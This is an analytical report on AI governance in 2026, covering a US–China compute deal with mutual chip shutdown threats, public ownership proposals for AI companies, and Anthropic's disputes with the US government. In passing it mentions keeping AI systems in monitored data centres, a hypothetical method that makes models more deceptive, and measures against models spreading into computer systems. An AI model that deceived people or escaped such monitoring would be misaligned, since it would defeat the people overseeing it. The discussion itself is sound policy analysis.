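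Plan A can work even if inspectors miss some chips. AI 2040 calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the deal is meant to have achieved its purpose by then. A commenter on the forum LessWrong adds that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would be a serious problem for a project that couldn't buy new ones.

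### A ceiling that rises

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but none could exceed a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments would raise together. The ceiling would rise quickly in the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as able as the most gifted people. Enormous numbers of these systems would then spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe. Until they succeeded, safety would depend mainly on keeping AI systems inside guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems would monitor them.

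Alexander gives several reasons for raising the ceiling. Arms control agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous training possible on equipment too small for inspectors to find, and a hidden project would get closer to success every year. If the deal lasts only ten or twenty years, its members have to use that time.

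A ceiling on capabilities is difficult to apply because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities. Scher and colleagues avoided this problem by capping training compute instead. The two governments would also limit each company's compute, which inspectors could measure, but the governments would still have to decide how much compute is safe to use with each new method.

### Published research and unpublished weights

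Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, including their algorithms. Other companies could then catch up, and outsiders could check what the leaders were doing. Companies would also have less reason to race for a breakthrough if they had to publish it.

That last effect may be weak. A company that publishes a method can still use it first, and researchers often like to publish, so the rule might attract good people to the work. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this argument persuasive when a podcast host put it to him. According to a comment under AI Futures Project's LessWrong post about the plan, he agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

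Another commenter thought that publishing was dangerous because someone might release a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. This commenter would restrict AI research to people with security clearance and have the US and China station officials in each other's laboratories. The reply was that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and either could use it secretly. Publishing has the same problem but would at least let independent researchers warn everyone else.

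From 2030, companies could publish research but not the weights of new advanced models. Nobody would search for copies of older models. The authors propose the ban because a company can't take back an open-weight model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, but he suspects that companies will stop releasing advanced open-weight models anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion.

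Kokotajlo seems less attached to the ban than many of his critics assume, and has said that Plan A "would still work OK" without it. When a commenter objected that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, one author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought better defences might prevent the worst results.

Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth AI produced. With enough compute and the published research, a company in one of these countries could train a model about as good as the American and Chinese ones.

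### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

Under the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Plan A would apply this doctrine to AI chips, under the name "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government could stop the other country's AI chips, but would expect to lose its own in retaliation.

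Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier described a looser arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. They thought states could do this fairly easily without the rival's consent. Under Plan A, both governments would agree to leave their chips open to attack, so neither could escape the threat by building better defences.

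An example with invented numbers shows when the threat works. Suppose each country has an income of 100 while the chips are running and would lose 40 if they all stopped. China considers secretly training a system above the ceiling, which would reduce American income to 30. If the United States found out, it would stop all the chips, because keeping 60 is better than keeping 30. China can predict this, so it expects cheating to reduce its own income from 100 to 60, and it keeps to the deal.

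In practice, the United States might only suspect a breach. If the probability of a real breach is *p*, waiting leaves it with an expected income of 100 − 70*p*. This is less than 60 only if *p* is above 4/7, so it should stop the chips only if it is at least 57% sure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles. A government worried about an AI system would have to rely on experts, who often disagree.

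The threat also becomes less believable as a country relies more on AI. If the United States would lose 60 by stopping the chips, it should wait until it is 86% sure of a breach. If it would lose more than 70, it should never stop them, even with proof. Plan A would increase countries' reliance on AI. The economy would roughly double every year during the slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, and AI would soon be able to do most office work. One possible reply is that a breach might lead to human extinction. A government that believed this would have a reason to act however much it relied on AI.

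The critique also raises the more awkward possibility that China stops the chips even though nobody has cheated. Suppose a shutdown would cost the United States 60 and China 20, and each government cares as much about its lead over the other as about its own income. Each government's score is then its income plus its lead, or its income minus the amount by which it trails.

| Situation | US income | Chinese income | US score | Chinese score |
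|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips keep running | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All chips stop, equal dependence on AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All chips stop, US depends more on AI | 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 |

In the last row, China loses a fifth of its income and still gains by its own measure, because the United States loses three-fifths. If China cared less than half as much about its lead as about its income, it would leave the chips running. The deal's stability would therefore depend partly on how hostile the two governments were, which the deal can't control.

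The United States has far more AI compute than China, so it would probably have more to lose, at least at first. An American president who foresaw this might refuse to sign. A Chinese leader might refuse because an unstable American president could stop the chips on a whim, a risk raised in the critique.

Unequal dependence would matter even if nobody ever stopped a chip. In the last row, China's power over the United States is 60 by Emerson's rule and American power over China is 20, so China would have an advantage of 40 in any argument about where to set the ceiling.

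### How arguments over the ceiling would end

In the AI 2040 scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that keep learning while people use them. Such systems would be very profitable, but a safety test done before release would provide little information about a system that could later learn new skills. Chinese regulators approve of the work, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

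The critique's main objection is that Plan A has no other way to settle disputes. Countries usually sign agreements so that they don't have to settle everything by threats. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, agreed to use its procedure for settling trade disputes. Under Plan A, two governments would put much of their economies at each other's mercy before agreeing on how to handle disagreements. The critic doubts that this omission is accidental, since any voting rule that satisfied the United States would probably be unacceptable to China.

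Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He also argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would improve on today's race, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. That may well be true once the deal is in force, but his reply does little to explain why anyone would sign it, which the critic had also asked.

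The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids some of these arguments because members agree on its numerical limits before they sign. However, its council acts by consensus, so a serious dispute between the United States and China would deadlock it too.

Many smaller disputes would never reach a president. A commenter under AI Futures Project's post imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of new training data. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints from academics about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator contacts its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the method makes models more deceptive.

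The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and proposed that the United States and China destroy the chip factories and lithography machines instead. Rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, so the world would have time to negotiate again if the deal collapsed. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful in a world that had given up advanced AI than in one where everybody had it.

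### Whether the plan spreads power

AI 2040 predicts that if the race continues and someone manages to control superintelligence, a tiny group of people will have the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Plan A is meant to prevent this by letting many companies reach the same ceiling. According to Alexander, AI 2040 forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least 25% as much compute as the leader.

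Five American companies already met that standard at the end of 2025. A quarter of OpenAI's compute was about 436,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five largest American developers, had 615,000. The forecast therefore describes about twice as many such companies as in 2025, with more of them outside the United States. This is a fairly modest change from today, but very different from what AI 2040 predicts without a deal.

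Ten companies could also have quite unequal shares of compute. If nine of them each had a quarter of the leader's compute, the leader would have about 31% of the total. The ceiling would limit what the leader could do with this advantage. A company with a quarter of the leader's compute would need four times as long to train the same model, but it could catch up while the leader waited at the ceiling.

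Plan A would spread the ability to build advanced AI among many companies while giving the American and Chinese governments the power to stop all of it. None of these companies would have full control over its own chips. A French company could train a model as good as OpenAI's and still lose its data centre in a dispute between the two governments. Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers.

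Most people would receive money from AI computing rather than control over it. Governments would auction permits for scarce computing and robots and use the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend, according to *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a summary of the scenario. In the scenario, the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. By then AI systems can do most office jobs, so people would depend heavily on the dividend but could no longer use strikes to force the government to keep paying it.

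Alexander answers that a slow transition gives people time to protect themselves. If superintelligence is developed publicly over a decade, voters and legislatures can use the power they still have to write rules that preserve it. In a secret race lasting a year or two, they might find out too late. This is probably the best argument that Plan A would spread power, though it depends on legislatures using the time well.

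### Who could read what people ask AI

Some early critics called the chip rules an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander replied that they look a lot like American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies also register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would call the rules tyranny. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories, since there are fewer of them.

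He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle to around the 95th percentile of industries ranked by regulatory burden. He points out that the January 2026 rule on exports of H200 chips already requires customer checks and laboratory tests, and that hardly anyone objected to it on grounds of freedom.

Phones and laptops would stay outside the rules at first, because AI 2040 estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. If the total computing power of consumer devices were about to double, governments might limit sales or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At the current rate, the doubling would happen in the mid-2030s.

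The comparison works well for registering hardware but not for the off-switch, since no foreign government can disable a medicine that a patient has already bought. It also doesn't address the more serious privacy objection, which is about what people do with AI once the chips are running.

Inspectors would check data centres partly by reading the traffic in their optical cables. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, governments could then read almost anything that anyone asked an AI system, at a time when people used AI for business, engineering and political campaigns. Companies would delete some users' conversations immediately, a practice known as zero data retention, but the plan would limit how much computing could have this protection:

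| Protection | Maximum compute worldwide (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Full zero data retention | 100,000 |
| A weaker version that applies only with some probability | 100 million |
| None | 100 billion |

If the world reached all three limits, a millionth of its AI compute would have full protection and about a thousandth would have the weaker kind. The 100,000 H100-equivalents are about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Much of the unprotected compute might run robots or do scientific research, so the loss of privacy for ordinary conversations may be smaller than these shares suggest. But people would have to use fairly weak models to get full protection.

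Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under nearly all the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they used it. He was also willing to protect a much larger share of AI use. Alexander added that companies already read some conversations. Months before a user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report that user to the police, and the company decided not to.

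A government with its own equipment in the data centre is still different from a company that reviews some conversations. One commenter pointed out that American officials now need a good reason to demand records from a company, or must lie about why they want them. With direct access to the cables, they wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

The ban on new open-weight models would also remove an alternative for people who trust neither their government nor the large AI companies. Few people run models on their own machines today, but the critic compares doing so to using strong encryption. If a reasonable number of ordinary people use it, the government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to.

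A supporter of the plan hoped that companies would compete on privacy, since the ceiling would stop them from competing on ability. European governments might also insist on secure AI to protect their own secrets and audit each other to confirm it. The critic doubted that those governments would offer the same protection to foreign citizens.

### Which terms governments would keep

Plan A combines terms that increase governments' power, such as the off-switch and the open-weight ban, with terms that limit it, such as privacy and public research. Governments could adopt the first group and drop the second. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government would ban open-weight models without making companies publish their algorithms.

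The two governments could also block their citizens from using other countries' models. Alexander notes that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to shut out American users. Ten companies in several countries would then do little for an American who could legally use only those the US government approved.

A commenter on the critique extended the argument to every plan that controls AI while spreading power. The commenter argued that each such plan has a very similar version in which those who carry it out keep the power for themselves, and that they will always prefer that version. Kokotajlo answered that there are degrees of concentration. He argued that control by several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less dangerous than control by one dictator, and that public research would make it harder for a president to seize power with AI.

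The mutual threat to stop chips would protect some of Plan A's terms better than others. The United States would have a strong reason to respond if China trained a model above the ceiling, but it would lose nothing if the Chinese government read its own citizens' conversations, and would hardly shut down its own economy to stop that. Each government would also insist on seeing the other's research but would have no similar reason to let the public see it, so the two could share their algorithms only with each other. For public research and privacy to last, people within each country would have to defend them through courts, elections or the press.

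Recent American policy gives the pessimists some support. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had created what amounts to a licensing system for AI models without publishing its framework. By mid-October it was still unclear which models the system covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. This is an example of a government adopting controls before openness, though it isn't a test of Plan A.

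In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue for starting with smaller steps because of this danger. They want to avoid creating a regulator that officials could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Their recommendations, like Plan A, would speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. But they would also try to extend the American lead over China so that the United States could negotiate from a stronger position, whereas Plan A would give up that lead in exchange for a tie.

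### Whether either government would agree

*AI 2040* argues that China would accept a tie because it is losing. The critic is less sure. The United States is ahead by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other things, and its leaders may not believe that such a short delay could be fatal. Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken the case for China to sign, but added that the United States would want a deal more if China caught up. The best time for an agreement may therefore be when both governments fear they could lose, which is hard to predict.

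Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan in *AI 2040* to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. *AI 2040* deliberately gives the United States unusually wise leaders, but it tries to have every other country follow its own interests.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would even connect AI with US–Chinese relations. That seemed less of a problem by September 2026 because, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

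The same reader's stronger objection was that the scenario never considers what happens if the US government takes over the AI companies. A president would have no reason to make a deal with China without believing that superintelligence was close and extremely dangerous, and a president who believed that would have little reason to leave it in private hands. Taking over unpopular companies could also win votes, and the reader thought that the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, might already provide the legal power. Plan A relies on competing companies to spread power, so a takeover would remove much of that protection even if the agreement on chips survived.

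## Public ownership of AI companies and clusters

"Nationalization" can mean that a government takes a share of AI companies' profits, enough votes to direct what the companies do, or control of the clusters themselves. The United States has had each of these without the others. It has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025, but has no seat on the board and has promised to vote as the board recommends on most questions. Its "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. President Wilson took over the running of the country's railways in December 1917, but their private owners kept their shares and received a guaranteed payment until the government returned the lines in 1920.

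A compute authority needs control of the clusters, because whoever controls them decides which models get trained. Most of the ownership proposals American politicians discussed in 2026 were instead about profits and shareholder votes. A government can gain control by law without buying shares, and in 2026 American officials threatened to use one such law, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without a law authorizing it.

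### Intel and OpenAI's offer of 5%

The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, according to The Daily Torch (2025), mostly out of grants it had already promised the company. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly told Intel's chief executive to resign, then dropped the demand after they met. That demand probably influenced Intel more than the shares could, since the government promised not to use most of its votes independently.

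In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. The talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would give up similar stakes. The Next Web (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, though none had commented. The shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children, or into another fund for the public.

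A 5% stake would not give the public much. If Anthropic joined on the same terms and were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion. A fund that paid out a twentieth of that each year could give each American about $7 a year. It is unclear whether the shares would carry votes, but even if they did, 5% of the votes would rarely be enough to change a decision.

OpenAI presents the idea as a way to share the gains from AI. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggest more self-interested motives, such as making friends with Trump or winning government contracts. Tom's Hardware notes that the offer became public days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model.

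Trump liked the general idea, saying public ownership "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump accounts, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). No AI developer seems to have handed over any shares by early December.

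### Half of every AI company

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, paid in newly issued shares. The government would own half of each company, ten times the stake OpenAI offered, and would have voting rights. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the government, halving each existing owner's percentage. If the company later issued shares to pay its engineers, it would have to give the government an equal number.

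The tax would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that this could be a huge number of companies, because the bill's text defines AI business very broadly. It includes:

- developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP;
- owning or running large AI data centres;
- making chips and other equipment for them;
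- making advanced robots.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI clusters from its search engine, although both use the same data centres. The American telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

A seven-member commission would manage the government's shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by House and Senate leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would use its votes to elect as many of its nominees as possible to each company's board. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit.

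With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. To pass something, it would need only a little support from other shareholders, which it could usually get. Founders would lose much of their control. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Because the government would get half of every class of shares, he would have only about 30% of the votes in Meta's AI business if it kept the same structure.

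Anthropic is a harder case. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a growing number of directors and eventually most of the board. The commission would get half of this stock too, so neither the commission nor the trust could elect those directors alone.

When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill, he said, "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. One clause in the bill might prevent this, because it bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. The commission could vote for OpenAI to delay a dangerous model, but it might break the law if it then voted for Anthropic and Google to wait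 as well so that OpenAI didn't lose its customers. The clause would also make it hard to pool the companies' clusters in a national project.

The fund's two purposes also conflict. Sanders expects it to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none, so the fund might not have that much cash. Under the bill, the payments can't force the commission to sell its shares, but it isn't clear where else the money would come from. If the commission covered most of the gap by selling 4% of its shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 33% after ten years, and it would lose its power to block decisions on its own.

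### What a shareholder in Anthropic or OpenAI would control

Anthropic had to publish details of its computing contracts before it listed its shares in November 2026. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

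Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It must pay whether or not it uses the computers, but only as the suppliers deliver them, as Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

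Control of Anthropic's board would bring real power over these machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least 66% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. But the company leases its chips, so it would have no right to keep them when a lease ended and would need its suppliers' agreement to get new ones. Its leases on Google's chips last five years, while some of its power contracts last 20 years.

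The contracts would also make slowing down expensive. If the government persuaded Anthropic to stop training for a year, the company would still owe its minimum payments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. That is more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026, so it has to grow quickly to pay for them, and a government that owned half of it would share that need.

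Anthropic plans to rely less on cloud companies that compete with it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes this as setting up its own data centres, but under the plan partners will provide the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. If the government took a stake in Anthropic, it would become part-owner of a company that still leases computing capacity, though from different suppliers.

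OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, involves even more parties. A joint venture that includes the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl built the data centre with borrowed money. Oracle rents it on a 15-year lease, fills it with Nvidia chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. If the government held half of OpenAI's shares, it would therefore own none of the buildings or chips, and it would have to go through Oracle to switch the cluster off.

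Besides a stake in the AI developers, the Sanders bill would take half of the companies that own the data centres and half of Nvidia. The commission would then have directors on both sides of the contract between Anthropic and Amazon. But American law could hardly make TSMC, in Taiwan, give shares to the US Treasury, so the commission would still depend on TSMC, the most important manufacturer of its chips, without owning any of it.

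### Testing, voluntary controls and a forecast of a government project

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill would not itself nationalize anything. Its only mention of nationalization is in a provision for the department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

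Developers would have to take part in the tests and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who refused couldn't release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer who cooperated could release a model even if it did badly, because the bill sets no pass mark. Unlike shares, a copy of the weights would give the government the technical means to run the model on its own computers, without relying on the companies that rent computing power to Anthropic or other developers.

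LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* recorded no action on the bill after the Senate sent it to a committee on the day it was introduced. The Sanders bill doesn't seem to have got any further. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had expected the government to do much more. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, and didn't think the state would necessarily buy the companies. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the partners would build a trillion-dollar cluster.

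By December 2026 there was no such project, and the companies still trained competing models on separate clusters. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, which links the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But it is a scientific research programme, and the leading AI companies kept their own laboratories. The dates Aschenbrenner gave have not passed, and he was right that security officials would become more involved. He also expected alarm about superintelligence to drive the government to act, but iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Trump doesn't share that alarm.

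Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

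Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the month, each company should have a team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should have announced how it will stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review whether the company is keeping the accord.

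The companies will hire the auditors, and the accord gives the government no legal power to stop a training run. Trump assigned the force to keep America ahead in superintelligence, so the people who check the companies' promises must also help the industry win. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a similar pair of jobs in 1954 and separated them twenty years later.

| Measure | Share of profits | Votes | Command of clusters | Position in early December 2026 |
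|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | 50% | Only through company boards | No vote; lapses on 3 January |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Unclear | None | No agreement announced |
| Intel stake | 9.9% | Mostly tied to the board's advice | None | Completed in August 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | None | None | None | In committee; lapses on 3 January |
| White House accord | None | None | None | First deadline on 31 December |
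| Aschenbrenner's project | Left open | Left open | Shared by government and companies | Has not happened |

### How the Chinese state owns and directs compute

In China the state owns some clusters outright. Three state-controlled telephone companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, reported AI computing capacity in mid-2025 equal to roughly 100,000 H100s, a little over a tenth of the official national total. China Telecom trains its own language models on Chinese-made chips, so there the state gets the profits, holds the votes and controls the machines. But the three companies together had only about 6% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of that year. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance train China's better-known models and probably own much more compute than the three state-controlled companies.

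Local governments also built or paid for AI data centres, and many of these had few customers. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the newly built capacity was idle. Local officials could order buildings and chips much more easily than they could find experienced engineers or developers who wanted to train a model there. The central government later planned a national network through which the telephone companies could help sell the spare capacity.

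State investment funds own shares in chipmakers and AI start-ups. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service looked at Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, and found that the government invested first in 71% of them. These investments often give the state some say in the firm's decisions, even when its stake is small. In 2021 a state-backed company acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors.

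China's government also gives orders to companies in which it may have no stake. In 2025 Reuters reported that it had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips, and a year later the government held up private companies' imports of Nvidia's H200. It could therefore decide which chips went into a private cluster without owning the cluster. But neither ownership nor orders gave China more chips, and state-owned clusters faced the same shortage of advanced hardware as private ones.

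### The case for ownership

Sanders argues that the public has contributed to AI, because developers trained their models on books, code, songs and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced. He concludes that the public should share in the wealth from AI and in decisions about it. The companies accept some of this argument. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

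A government can also raise money from AI companies through taxes. The United States already takes 21% of corporate profits, which is more than it would get from a 5% stake. But a shareholder gains as soon as the shares rise, while a company can grow for years before it has profits to tax. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Most of that loss was an accounting change, and investors still valued the company at more than $1 trillion a few months later.

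The democratic argument for public ownership depends on voting power. Sanders objects that a few billionaires now make decisions that affect everyone, and his proposed commission would have to publish how it voted at least every three months. Regulators can also overrule a company, but only if a law covers the decision, and they often learn of it late. A company director learns of plans earlier and can object to a training run even if it is legal.

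Aschenbrenner's case for a government project was mainly about security. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence would be too powerful a weapon to leave to the head of a start-up. Public ownership of shares would do little about either problem. A government would need guards, background checks and control over who could enter the data centre, and it could require these under a contract or a licence. The security argument therefore supports government control of the clusters much more than the Sanders bill.

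### The case against

A government that owns shares in a company has a reason to protect their value. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that the government would profit from helping such companies grow. Ely Sandler writes in *State Capitalism in America* that US government departments have already promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments.

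Tax revenue gives governments a similar interest in profits, but they still regulate cigarettes. The temptation to avoid such rules would probably be stronger if voters received the money directly. Under Sanders's plan, a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would also cut each American's yearly payment by about $100, which would make even a good rule hard for most politicians to defend.

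Conservative critics worry more about who will hold the shares next. *America, the Hedge Fund* (The Daily Signal, 2026) quotes DeHaven, who warns that a future Democratic administration could use Trump's stakes to get the results it wanted from companies. *Pence Lobbies Congress Against Trump Proposal in Escalating Feud* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a group linked to former vice president Mike Pence made the same objection to a sovereign wealth fund after the Intel deal. Norway's fund, which Sanders admires, limits the risk by owning no more than 10% of any listed company.

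The president could remove members of Sanders's commission only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct, and former employees of AI companies would have to wait two years before joining. However, four members from one party would be enough to win every vote, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress protect officials from dismissal. A president who could replace the commissioners would control half the votes at nearly every large American AI company.

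The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that a government shareholder would protect established companies and make the industry less innovative. Under the Sanders bill, a start-up's owners would lose half of the company when its AI revenue passed $200 million, so they would benefit from crossing that threshold only if they expected the company to more than double in value. The government would also own half of every large competitor, so it would gain little when one took customers from another. The ban on coordination covers deliberate collusion, but it doesn't give the commission a reason to want the companies to compete.

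The Congressional Research Service expects that the companies or their shareholders might also challenge the transfer in court as unconstitutional. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, which may be why Sanders wrote his bill as a tax. A judge would have to decide whether a demand for half of a company counts as a tax.

DeHaven also describes government ownership as a ratchet that will keep tightening unless someone stops it. American history offers some evidence against this. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency set up to rescue the banks, owned stakes in about half of them in the mid-1930s. Congress closed it in the 1950s, after senators found that political connections had influenced its loans. In 2009 the government acquired 61% of the carmaker General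 Motors, and by the end of 2013 it had sold every share, at a loss of about $11 billion. But both were rescues of companies in trouble, and a government might be much less willing to sell its shares in a company that was earning it a lot of money.

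## Disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026

The US government came into conflict with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, twice in 2026. In the winter the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to withdraw its newest models because people might get around their safeguards, and Anthropic complied. Both disputes were about models and contracts, and the government never tried to take over the clusters Anthropic trains on. They are therefore only indirect evidence about control of compute, but they show what an AI company can gain or lose by refusing a state.

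### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first developer of advanced AI to supply agencies doing classified work, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish report based on one by the BBC. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had to agree not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

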